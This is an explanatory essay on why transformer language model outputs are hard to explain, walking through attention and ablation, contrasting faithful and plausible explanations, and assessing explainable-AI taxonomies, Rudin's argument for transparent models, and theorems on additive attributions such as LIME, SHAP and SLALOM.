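# Why the outputs of transformer language models are hard to explain, and what explainable-AI taxonomies offer

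## How a transformer produces an output, and what explaining it could mean

A transformer language model is a neural network that continues text. It takes in a passage as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program then picks one, adds it to the passage and runs the network again. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini work this way. Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that develops methods for telling people why an AI system produced a particular result. Its taxonomies sort those methods by what they explain and how.

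Anyone who has a transformer model's files can look up every number in its computation, but the people who built it usually cannot say why it produced one word and not another. Following a single prediction from beginning to end helps show how both can be true.

### One prediction, step by step

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The sensible next word is "Mary", and the model nearly always assigns it a higher probability than "John".

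The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers learned during training, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position to which every layer adds its result. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets layers pass results to one another.

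Each layer has two parts. In the first, several attention heads work in parallel, moving information between positions. A head multiplies the vector x at each position by three matrices, Q, K and V, to get a query, a key and a value:

qᵢ = Qxᵢ,  kⱼ = Kxⱼ,  vⱼ = Vxⱼ

The head scores position j for position i by multiplying the query qᵢ and the key kⱼ entry by entry and summing the products. In GPT-2 a position can draw only on itself and on earlier positions. A function called softmax then turns the scores into attention weights, which lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1:

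aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ)

Finally the head averages the value vectors using these weights, multiplies the average by a fourth matrix, O, and adds the result to the residual stream:

xᵢ ← xᵢ + O Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ

Suppose a head compares its query with three positions and gets scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each by the sum gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the three value vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the weighted average is (0.76, 0.33). Real heads do the same with vectors of 64 or 128 numbers.

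The second part of the layer is the MLP layer, which transforms the vector at each position without looking at the others. It passes the vector through a bank of neurons, typically four times as many as the vector has entries, applies a non-linear function and adds the result to the stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix, which yields a logit, or raw score, for every token in the vocabulary. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. (The equations here leave out some bookkeeping, such as the rescaling of vectors before each layer.)

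### How big the models are

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, or 144 in all. Current models are far larger. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the design of an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, and the model card *Kimi K3* gives the dimensions of a still larger one, which the company Moonshot released in July 2026.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Parameters | Parameters used per token |
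|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 12 | 124 million | all |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61 | 128 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion |
| Kimi K3 | 93 | 96 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |

The last two columns differ because the newer models split their MLP layers into many "experts" and run only a few for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs 6 of 384 experts in each layer, plus one that runs for every token.

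They also depart from the textbook equations. DeepSeek-V4-Pro merges the keys and values of neighbouring tokens, 4 at a time in some layers and 128 at a time in others, so much of its attention goes to blends of tokens. It also widens the residual stream fourfold, and *Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories* (2026) describes two more recent models, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and GLM-5.3-Flash, that keep four parallel streams. In Kimi K3, 69 of the 93 layers use a form of linear attention, which maintains a running summary of the text instead of computing a softmax over all earlier positions. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, the successor, K3.1 Pro, came out in November 2026 and keeps those 69 layers. In the other 24, each query now draws on at most 2,048 selected positions. Findings about GPT-2's attention heads may therefore not apply to such models.

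### Why access to every weight is not an explanation

Elhage and colleagues compare studying transformers to reverse engineering a compiled program. A programmer who has only the machine code can see every instruction, but not the variable names and comments that said what the instructions were for. A transformer is harder to understand because its parameters were set by training, and nobody ever wrote a readable version. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, says that the strategies its models learn "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

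There is no reason to expect a single entry in a residual stream vector, such as the 300th, to have a fixed meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, and rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match. This would change every entry in every vector of the stream without changing the model's outputs.

The computation is also too long for a person to follow. Someone reading one parameter per second without a break would need about four years for GPT-2 small, and over 1,500 years for the parameters DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses on a single token. A complete printout of the arithmetic would be accurate but useless. An explanation has to leave out almost everything, and it is hard to know what can be omitted without making the explanation false. A short decision tree avoids this problem because a person can follow it directly. XAI researchers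 call this property transparency and distinguish several levels of it.

### Four questions in one

"Why did the model say that?" is at least four questions, as a medical example shows. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, the details of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe abdominal pain, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and mildly raised liver enzymes. They asked which one other symptom a doctor should ask about, and the model answered visual disturbances.

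One way to explain an output is to identify which input tokens mattered. Input attribution methods do this by scoring each token's contribution to the output. Here, the pregnancy contributed most to the diagnosis behind the answer, followed by blood pressure.

Someone can also ask for the internal steps that led to an output. The researchers found activity in the network that represented preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, although the word was not in the prompt. When they suppressed that activity, the model's preferred answer changed to decreased appetite, a symptom of the bile-duct and gallbladder disorders that the model had also represented.

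Neither answer explains what in training produced the behaviour. The model must have learned the link between preeclampsia and eyesight from some documents, but the trained weights don't record which ones. To identify them, one would have to estimate how the model would have behaved if it had been trained without particular documents.

The patient or her doctor may also want a reason to act on the suggestion. The model gave one when it said that visual disturbances are a warning sign that preeclampsia may be turning severe. Whether that is a good reason depends on the medical facts, not on how the model reached its answer. Even a perfect diagram of the model's internal steps might give them nothing they could check or dispute. Much confusion about explainable AI comes from presenting an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another.

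### "Why this and not that?"

All four questions are more precise when they name an alternative, which makes them what philosophers call contrastive questions. For the sentence about the drink, the vague question "why Mary?" becomes "why Mary and not John?", which corresponds to a specific quantity in the model, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 sentences of this type, Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name.

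The subtraction cancels whatever raises both names equally, such as the grammatical cue that a person is likely to come next. It leaves the part of the computation that distinguishes the two people, which depends on the repetition of "John". But the choice of alternative also determines what the explanation leaves out. The right name got an average probability of only 49%, and little of the rest went to the wrong name. Asking "Why Mary and not *the*?" would bring back the grammatical cue that the first contrast removed. A reader therefore needs to know which alternative a contrastive explanation uses.

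### Removing a part to see what it does

Researchers test claims about internal steps mainly by ablation, which means removing or replacing a component's output and seeing what changes. The simplest version sets the output to zero. But zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may rely on the component's usual average, which is perhaps why Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zeroing. They switched to mean ablation, replacing a head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This average preserved the information that a name belonged there but not which name it was.

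Even a careful ablation can mislead. Certain heads in GPT-2 small copy the right name to the end of the sentence. When researchers removed them, other heads that do not normally copy the name began to do so. Similarly, the model still did the task well after losing any single MLP layer except the first, but could not do it at all after losing every MLP layer after the first. A part may therefore contribute to the intact model's output even if removing it changes little. Ablation shows how a damaged model behaves, and inferring how the intact model works takes further argument.

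### Faithful, plausible, or both

Explanations are often judged on their faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computed. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a person, whether or not it is faithful.

A language model's explanation of its answer can differ from the computation that produced it. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered that 36 + 59 is 95. When asked how it got there, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Few readers would doubt this explanation, because schools teach addition that way. But when Lindsey and colleagues traced the computation, they found that one pathway estimated the sum at about 92, while another determined that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The model combined these results to get 95, without carrying the 1.

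Their tracing used a substitute network that copies the model imperfectly, so the diagram is a hypothesis. An intervention on the original model supports part of it. The "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" component was also active when the model completed the year in a journal citation. Replacing it with the component for two numbers ending in 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8.

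The example also shows a weakness in the many tests of faithfulness that compare outputs. Wang and colleagues count a circuit (a subset of the model's components) as faithful if it performs the task as well as the whole model. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) uses the related term fidelity for how closely an explanation predicts the model's outputs when the input changes slightly. Carrying the 1 would pass such a test on every sum the model gets right, even though the model computes the answers differently. Matching outputs is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account of the model's steps.

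### One output or the whole model

A local explanation covers a single input, while a global one is supposed to hold across inputs. LIME, a widely used local method from 2016, fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour near one input and treats its coefficients as the contributions of the input's features. The tracing by Lindsey and colleagues is also local, because it holds the attention weights fixed at their values for one prompt. Elhage and colleagues gave a global explanation of a tiny model with one layer of attention and no MLP layers. They converted its weights into tables that show how any token alters the chances of any other, and these tables hold for every text the model could receive.

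Most work on language models falls somewhere between explaining a single output and explaining the model's general behavior. The account of "Mary" and "John" covers sentences built from 15 templates, and how far it extends beyond them needs to be tested. Similarly, the finding that the patient's pregnancy counted for more than her blood pressure comes from one prompt, and it would be a mistake to read it as the model's general policy without testing it on others.

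### Where the difficulty might come from

Several properties of transformers could make their outputs hard to explain, and they call for different remedies. One is that inputs interact, even within a single attention head. If the last of the earlier scores 2, 1 and 0 is raised to 2, the weights become 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. The first token's weight falls from 0.67 to 0.42, although its score and value vector haven't changed. Any number offered as "the contribution of the first token" therefore depends on what else is in the text.

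Additional layers make a transformer's output harder to explain. From the second layer on, heads work with vectors that already mix several tokens, so the vector at "John" no longer represents that token alone, and the number of paths from input to output multiplies with each layer. Concepts also have to share space in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has entries to carry their results. Single neurons also tend to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers think this is partly because of superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has neurons.

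Scale seems the easiest of these difficulties to address. More computing power and automated analysis make it possible to examine 7,800 attention heads, too many for a person, but they cannot divide an interaction into separate contributions if it has none.

Outputs may also be hard to explain because the model does some reasoning that it never writes down. Many current models produce a chain of thought, a stretch of reasoning text before the answer, but this text can be an incomplete explanation because a good deal can happen between one token and the next. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found an intermediate step for Texas inside the network, although the word "Texas" was in neither the prompt nor the reply. They also found a shortcut that led more directly to the answer.

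## What general explainable-AI taxonomies classify

Researchers had published dozens of surveys and taxonomies of explanation methods before most people had used a language model. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, by Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019; published in a journal in 2020), reviews about 400 works and presents one of the most influential taxonomies. The review contains one scheme for machine learning in general and another for deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Trying to place a transformer in these schemes shows which kinds of model they were designed for.

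### Where the categories came from

Much of the general scheme comes from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016). Lipton complained that researchers kept calling models interpretable without defining the term. He distinguished transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which covers what else people can learn from a model once it exists. He described three levels of transparency and four kinds of post-hoc explanation. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues kept all of these, added two more kinds of post-hoc explanation, and changed how the levels of transparency relate to each other.

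*Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) supplied the basis of the deep-learning scheme and also summarizes two other works that shaped the field. Guidotti and colleagues (2018) sorted methods by the problem they address: explaining a whole black-box model, explaining one of its outcomes, inspecting it, or designing a transparent model instead. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) sorted ways of testing explanations: on real users with real tasks, on people with simplified tasks, or without people, using a formal measure as a stand-in.

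### The audience in the definition

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues started from a definition of explainable AI by the US defence research agency DARPA, which wanted techniques that let people understand, trust and manage AI systems. They thought this definition neglected other purposes, such as checking for fairness or suggesting causes. They defined an AI system as explainable to a particular audience if the details or reasons it gives make its functioning "clear or easy to understand". Whether an explanation is clear depends entirely on the audience, which might be developers, doctors, managers, regulators or the people a decision affects.

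Explainability depends on both the system and its audience. In their survey, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues classify logistic regression, a simple statistical model, as transparent, but non-experts may still need charts to follow it. They cite a study in which people estimated outcomes correctly 10% of the time from probabilities and 46% of the time from natural frequencies, such as "3 out of 100".

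The definition does not explicitly mention faithfulness, although the survey earlier repeats a description from Guidotti and colleagues in which an explanation is both an accurate proxy for the system and comprehensible to humans. Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it carried the 1 would make its arithmetic easy for most audiences to understand, but the claim was wrong. The audience judges clarity and usually cannot see the computation, which weakens the objection that a false account does not make the model's functioning clear.

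### Three levels of transparency

In the survey, a model is transparent if people can understand it by itself. A simulatable model is simple enough for a person to think through as a whole. In a decomposable model, a person can make sense of every input, parameter and calculation. In an algorithmically transparent model, a person can work out how the model gets from input to output, using mathematical analysis if necessary. A decision tree with a handful of questions is simulatable, a larger one is only decomposable, and a huge one with complicated questions is only algorithmically transparent.

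Barredo Arrieta and colleagues nest the levels of transparency, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Lipton did not nest them, and a simple counterexample is a formula that adds up three anonymous columns of data. The formula is simulatable because anyone can compute it, but it isn't decomposable because nobody can say what its inputs mean.

The survey applies the levels to eleven types of model. Six of them, including linear models, decision trees and sets of rules, can reach all three levels if they are small enough. The other five reach none: tree ensembles, which combine many decision trees; support vector machines, an older type of classifier; and multi-layer, convolutional and recurrent neural networks. Transformers are not on the list, but the same tests apply to them.

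### Where a transformer fails

Lipton suggests that a person should be able to take a simulatable model's input and parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. He points out that a decision tree may be enormous while the path to any one prediction is short, so size can be measured for the whole model or for a single prediction. The two measures also differ for mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which uses only a small part of its parameters for each token but is still too large on both. Lipton grants that "reasonable" is vague, though perhaps only by several orders of magnitude. The arithmetic in these models is elementary, but even a loose time limit could hardly allow the years a person would need just to read GPT-2 small's parameters, let alone the centuries for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

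Transformers fail the decomposability criterion for a different reason. Their inputs meet it, since they are mostly readable words and pieces of words. Lipton even sees an advantage for neural networks here, because linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to match their accuracy. The calculations also meet it in a limited sense, since anyone can learn what a softmax does. The parameters and intermediate values do not. One can rotate the whole residual stream without changing the outputs, so a single entry has no fixed meaning, and neither does a parameter that reads from it. This argument does not apply to the neurons in MLP layers, but many of them respond to several unrelated things.

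Barredo Arrieta and colleagues add that people must be able to understand every part of a decomposable model without additional tools. To interpret transformers, researchers now use sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few internal features. Even if these worked perfectly, the transformer would not be decomposable by this definition, because the sparse autoencoder is an additional tool.

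Algorithmic transparency is harder to judge because authors use the term for two different things. Lipton used it for transparency of the learning algorithm. For a linear model, people understand how the error changes with the parameters and can prove that training will reach a unique solution. A transformer has no unique solution, since every rotation of the residual stream gives different parameters with the same outputs. *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) also counts the lack of a unique solution against the transparency of deep models. Because the rotated copies behave identically, this matters less in practice than another problem Lipton raised, which is that nobody could guarantee in advance that the training methods for neural networks would work on a new problem.

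Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define algorithmic transparency as understanding how a model gets from input to output. But they give Lipton's reason for why deep networks lack it, which is that nobody can fully survey how the error depends on the parameters. Knowing how training finds the parameters is different from knowing what the finished model will do with them. Some later papers keep only the part about getting from input to output. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) requires only that a user can inspect the model through mathematical analysis. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which still uses Lipton's three levels, requires the process from input to output to be fully open to scrutiny.

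A transformer with published weights arguably passes this looser test, because its equations fit on a page and anyone can download the parameters. It fails a stricter condition that Barredo Arrieta and colleagues mention for linear models, which is that the user can understand how the model will act in every situation it may face. The tables that Elhage and colleagues extracted from a model with one layer of attention come close to meeting this condition, but nobody has equivalent tables for a full-sized model.

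### Six kinds of explanation after the fact

A model that fails all three tests needs a post-hoc explanation. Lipton described the first four kinds in the table, and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues added the last two.

| Kind | What the audience gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Words or symbols that describe the model's behaviour | A second model that puts a game-playing program's strategy into words |
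| Visualization | A picture of the model's behaviour | A two-dimensional map with similar internal vectors close together |
| Local | An account that holds for one region of inputs | A map of the pixels that would most affect an image's label if they changed |
| By example | Cases that resemble the one in question | Other tumours that the model represents in a similar way |
| By simplification | A surrogate model, simpler than the original | A decision tree fitted to a neural network |
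| Feature relevance | A score for each input | Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs |

The kinds of explanation overlap because they depend on different criteria. "Text" and "visualization" describe an explanation's form, "local" describes how much of the model's behavior it covers, and "simplification" describes how it was made. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues put LIME under both simplification and local explanation, and it could also go under feature relevance.

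Newer methods for language models are even harder to classify. To trace the answer about preeclampsia, Lindsey and colleagues built a simpler substitute network, restricted it to one prompt, scored how much its parts influenced each other and drew the result as a diagram, so their method fits four of the six kinds. A circuit, such as the one Wang and colleagues found for "Mary" and "John", doesn't clearly fit any of them. It is simpler than the whole model, but explanation by simplification means building a new system, and a circuit is part of the original.

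None of the six categories guarantees faithfulness. Lipton's example of a text explanation is a program that learned to describe a game-playing agent's strategy by imitating human players' descriptions of their own strategies. He notes that the program's descriptions may be plausible without matching the agent's decisions. He also warns against tuning explanations to satisfy people, and compares the risk to college admissions, where praise for an applicant's "leadership" has sometimes disguised racial or gender discrimination.

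### Processing, representation and attention

The deep-learning scheme starts with what an explanation describes. Gilpin and colleagues distinguish explanations of processing, which show why a particular input leads to a particular output, from explanations of representation, which describe what information the network contains. They compare the first to a program's execution trace and the second to its data structures.

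In Lindsey and colleagues' medical example, the score for the patient's pregnancy concerns processing, while the discovery of activity for preeclampsia concerns representation. Suppressing that activity changed the model's answer, which connects the two by showing that the network used the information. According to Gilpin and colleagues, researchers who study representations typically check whether part of a network helps with some other task. This test is weaker because it can show that information is present, but not that the network used it for a given output.

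The scheme also has a third branch, for networks whose design makes them easier to explain. Gilpin and colleagues put attention in this branch and cite *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. They reason that attention weights directly reveal which information passes through a network, even though the weights are not trained to serve as explanations. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues adopted this branch too. A transformer would therefore be opaque in their general scheme and partly self-explaining in their deep-learning scheme. Both could be right if attention weights explain outputs, but the classification is based on the assumption that they do, which experiments need to test.

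The survey, published the same year GPT-2 came out, hardly mentions transformers. Its deep-learning section covers multi-layer, convolutional and recurrent networks in turn. A short passage on hybrid methods describes a diagram of attention in a model that composes music, with arcs from earlier notes to the ones they influence. The passage adds that transformers can help explain image captions.

Some of the survey's conclusions depend on this focus. For example, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues consider convolutional networks easier to explain than other types because people are good at understanding images. A reader can quickly recognize a highlighted dog in a photograph, but when words in a paragraph are highlighted, the reader still has to guess what information the model took from those words.

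### One taxonomy from seventy surveys

Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed over 70 surveys, most of them from 2019 to 2021, and combined their taxonomies into one. They matched up synonyms and arranged the categories in the order someone might follow to build an explanation system. The first part defines the problem by the model's task and how interpretable the model already is. The second covers the explanation method, including what access it needs, what it produces and whether users can interact with it. The last covers metrics, which it divides as Doshi-Velez and Kim do.

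This arrangement treats many of the older categories as separate properties that one method can combine. LIME, for example, can now be classified as both a simplification and a local explanation. It needs access only to a model's inputs and outputs, and it produces an explanation that is valid near one input and shows which features mattered.

Schwalbe and Finzel also list what an explanation can be about: a model's processing, its inner representations, its development during training, its uncertainty or its data. Of the four questions people may mean by "why did the model say that?", the three about inputs, internal steps and training fit this list. The fourth, which asks for a reason a patient could act on, fits less easily because the answer depends on what the patient needs, and Schwalbe and Finzel leave the analysis of particular uses to other work.

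Even after their terms are merged, taxonomies can classify the same model differently, and a reader who relied on only one would not see the disagreement. In their survey, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues judge that support vector machines meet none of the three levels of transparency. *Explainable AI* (2021) counts them as transparent, and Schwalbe and Finzel do too, provided the function that compares data points is not too complex.

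Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, argued that one existing approach may not be enough to classify XAI methods. He proposed three remedies, which were a taxonomy that incorporates the others, a database of methods, and a decision tree that helps people choose among them. The database seems the most flexible because it can record several properties of a method without ranking them. But even a complete database would not show whether a method is faithful on a given transformer.

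### The challenges on the 2020 list

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues ended their review with a long list of challenges, the most basic of which was inconsistent vocabulary. Researchers used "feature importance" and "feature relevance" for the same idea, and called similar pictures saliency maps, heatmaps or attributions. The history of algorithmic transparency also shows the opposite problem, where one term covers two ideas.

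The field also lacked an agreed metric. Researchers can measure a simplified model by counting its parameters, but Barredo Arrieta and colleagues saw no equally clear way to measure how much a picture or a sentence improves understanding. Existing tests included satisfaction questionnaires, ways of eliciting people's mental models, and computational measures of fidelity. They wanted more general and quantifiable tests, and suggested using psychology and the social sciences to create "objectively convincing explanations". This goal is risky because a convincing explanation is plausible but may not be faithful. Gilpin and colleagues had already relayed a warning that relying on human ratings favours simple descriptions and can lead researchers to build persuasive systems instead of transparent ones.

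A third challenge was the trade-off between performance and interpretability. The survey uses similar words for two different trade-offs. The first is in choosing a model, since a simpler model may be easier to understand but make worse predictions. The second is in describing an existing model, where someone has to choose between a simple description and a complete one. Gilpin and colleagues treat a full printout of a network's operations and parameters as the most complete description. They recommend judging a method by how it performs across the whole range from simple to complete, so that users can ask for more detail.

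Barredo Arrieta and colleagues describe a closely related problem, which they call the approximation dilemma. An explanation has to be simple enough for its audience but still represent the model's essential features. Their definition of explainability makes this harder because different audiences need different amounts of simplification. A regulator and a patient might need separate explanations of the same output, each with its own omissions, and someone would have to check both against the model.

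### Rudin's case for transparent models

In her 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should avoid the dilemma where they can by using models that are interpretable from the start. Schwalbe and Finzel trace her motivation to the right to explanation and the effects of opaque models on society. She also argued that an explanation that matched a black box in every case would be equivalent to the black box, so a simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases.

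Lipton describes a case that shows why someone might want a transparent model in medicine. A model for predicting deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk. The pattern was real, but it arose because hospitals treated these patients more aggressively. If doctors had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would have received less of the treatment that kept them alive. If a model lists a separate effect for each condition, a doctor can see the mistake and object to it.

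A transparent model may be less accurate than a complex one, depending on the problem. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues agree that complex models are not inherently more accurate, citing problems where the data are well structured and the available features are good. They recommend considering interpretable models first. But they think interpretability does trade off against accuracy when the function to be learned is complex, the data are varied and there is enough data to train a complex model.

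Others put more weight on the drawbacks of requiring interpretable models. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, accept that such models are sometimes as accurate as others, but call restricting machine learning to them "often a severe limitation". They prefer explanation methods that treat the model as a black box, so developers can use any model. Lipton worries that insisting on transparency to win doctors' trust in the short term could hinder better health care later. He also notes that human decision-makers don't meet any of his three definitions of transparency.

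Language is close to the worst case for Rudin's proposal. Predicting the next word is a complex task, and text is abundant and extremely varied, so all the conditions for a real trade-off hold. Nobody has a model that is transparent in any of Lipton's senses and writes as well as a large transformer. Rudin's argument still applies when a bank or a court considers using a language model for a decision that a short formula could make about as well. No such formula exists for writing essays or computer code, or for answering open-ended questions.

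## Proofs about the limits of explanations

Researchers have proved theorems about what post-hoc explanations can achieve for models too complex to be transparent. Some concern the form of an explanation, such as one score per token, and others concern how long it takes to find an explanation. All the theorems rest on assumptions, and real language models often meet only some of them.

### Explanations that add up

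Many input attribution methods treat an output as a sum of contributions from the tokens. LIME does this explicitly. To explain how a model classified a text, it deletes words at random, runs the model on each shortened text and fits a linear surrogate model to the outputs. If zᵢ is 1 when token i remains and 0 when it is gone, the surrogate is

g(z) = b + Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ

LIME looks for the surrogate that minimizes

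Σ_z π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the model's output for a shortened text, π(z) gives more weight to texts closer to the original, and Ω(g) penalizes surrogates that use many tokens. The weights wᵢ are the explanation.

Shapley values involve no explicit surrogate. They come from game theory, where the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way to divide a team's winnings. For a text of n tokens, let v(S) be the model's output when it sees only the tokens in the set S. The Shapley value of token i is

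φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S of the other tokens. This amounts to adding the tokens one at a time in every possible order and averaging how much the output changes when token i arrives. A text of n tokens has 2ⁿ sets, so in practice methods such as SHAP estimate the values from a sample.

Leemann and colleagues point out that people can read these values as an implicit additive model: if a token contributed φᵢ, removing it should lower the output by φᵢ. This reading can fail even for a two-word review. Suppose a sentiment model outputs 0 for an empty text, −1 for "not", 2 for "good" and −2 for "not good", with positive numbers for favourable reviews. Adding "good" raises the output by 2 if it comes first but lowers it by 1 if "not" is already there, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.5. The value for "not" is −2.5, and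 the two values correctly sum to −2. But deleting "good" from "not good" raises the output by 1, whereas the additive reading predicts a fall of 0.5.

If LIME weights the four texts equally and applies no penalty, it gives the same two scores plus a constant of 0.75, and the resulting formula is off by 0.75 on each of the four outputs. No additive formula comes closer, because the effect of "good" depends on whether "not" is present.

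### Why a transformer cannot add up its tokens

Negation is a hard case for any additive explanation. Leemann and colleagues proved that simple transformers cannot behave additively even when their task is additive, for example when each word in a review counts for or against the film.

Their proof concerns a transformer that sorts texts into two classes. Its output is the difference between the two classes' logits, the same kind of quantity as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The model computes this output from the vector at a single position, r. In GPT-2 this is the last position, and in BERT, a 2018 model from Google that reads the whole text at once, it is the first. With one layer, the output depends on only two things, which are the vector that position r starts with and the weighted average that the attention head delivers there:

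F = G(xᵣ, Σⱼ aᵣⱼvⱼ)

If the model has no information about positions, every copy of "perfect" has the same starting vector and the same value vector v in the texts "perfect", "perfect perfect" and "perfect perfect perfect". The attention weights always sum to 1, so the weighted average is v however many copies there are. Neither input to G changes, so the output stays the same. No choice of parameters can make the transformer match an additive model that gives "perfect" a weight of 1.5, because that model outputs 1.5, 3 and 4.5 for the three texts, each plus the same constant.

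The first proposition covers a single layer with one or more heads, and additive models whose weights depend on a token's position. The only exceptions are functions that are constant or depend entirely on the first token. A corollary extends the result to any number of layers. All copies of "perfect" still have identical vectors after the first layer, so the same argument applies to each later layer.

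The proof leaves out positional information, which real models have. With it, a transformer could in theory tell one "perfect" from three. Leemann and colleagues reply that the rest of the network would then have to undo the softmax for every possible text, and the number of texts grows exponentially with length. They argue that networks of reasonable size could not learn to do this, which is a weaker claim than the theorem. The proof also relies on texts made up only of copies of one token. BERT usually puts a special marker at the start of a text, and if the marker and the words get equal scores, one copy of "perfect" receives half the attention, two together receive two-thirds and three receive three-quarters. The output can then change with the number of copies, although the average still levels off instead of growing steadily.

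Experiments on unmodified models support the conclusion. Leemann and colleagues created a dataset with a ten-word vocabulary, in which each word added a fixed amount to the log odds of a positive label. They trained BERT, GPT-2 and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on this data and tested them on repetitions of "perfect". The outputs barely changed with the number of repetitions, and adding layers did not help, while a two-layer network without attention learned the additive rule fairly well. Each copy of the word should have received a SHAP value of 1.5, but for BERT and GPT-2 the values were too high in short texts and too low in long ones. These explanations did not recover the rule that had generated the data, because the transformers had not learned it.

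The theorem rules out a perfect match across all texts up to some length. LIME is only meant to approximate the model near one text, and the theorem sets no minimum for the error there, so researchers have to measure it.

### Two scores per token

Leemann and colleagues propose a surrogate that copies the softmax instead of avoiding it. The Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model (SLALOM) gives each token a value v, which is the output the token would produce alone, and an importance s, which determines how much it counts beside other tokens:

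F(t) = Σᵢ αᵢ v(tᵢ),  αᵢ = exp(s(tᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s(tⱼ))

In one film review, "the" had a positive value but very low importance, so other words easily outweighed it. A single score cannot distinguish such a word from one that is neutral but important.

Transformers can represent this formula exactly. If a model follows it, 2V − 1 runs of the model are enough to recover all the scores for a vocabulary of V tokens, or 99 runs for a vocabulary of 50. Computing exact Shapley values for a text of 50 tokens would take 2⁵⁰ runs, which is over a quadrillion.

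To test fidelity, the researchers deleted up to ten tokens from a text and used each explanation to predict the change in the model's output. The most accurate version of SLALOM had up to 70% less squared error than the next-best method. With 5,000 samples per explanation, this version took 3.8 seconds, compared with 3.9 for LIME and 11.6 for SHAP. A faster version took 2.0 seconds. Methods based on the model's gradients took 0.01 to 0.02 seconds, because they run the model once or a few times.

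SLALOM lost its advantage in a test that looked only at how explanations ranked the tokens, where it tied with SHAP on average across three models. An additive explanation can therefore identify the most influential words well but predict poorly what happens when they are removed. Most of the experiments used BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 to classify reviews, though the researchers also tried SLALOM on a transformer with 7 billion parameters.

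SLALOM also has a structural limit, because its output is a weighted average of the tokens' values and so always lies between the lowest and the highest. If "not" has a value of −1 and "good" has a value of 2, SLALOM cannot produce −2 for "not good", whatever importance each token has. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that SLALOM does not cover the meaning of phrases, clauses or sentences.

### What a reader can infer from a score

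People usually use attributions to learn what would happen if the input were different. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival. The theorems show that this inference is unsafe in general.

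The proofs apply to methods that are both complete and linear. A complete method gives the input's features scores that sum to the difference between the model's output for that input and its average output over a baseline, which may be the training data or a single blank input. A method is linear, in this sense, if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input.

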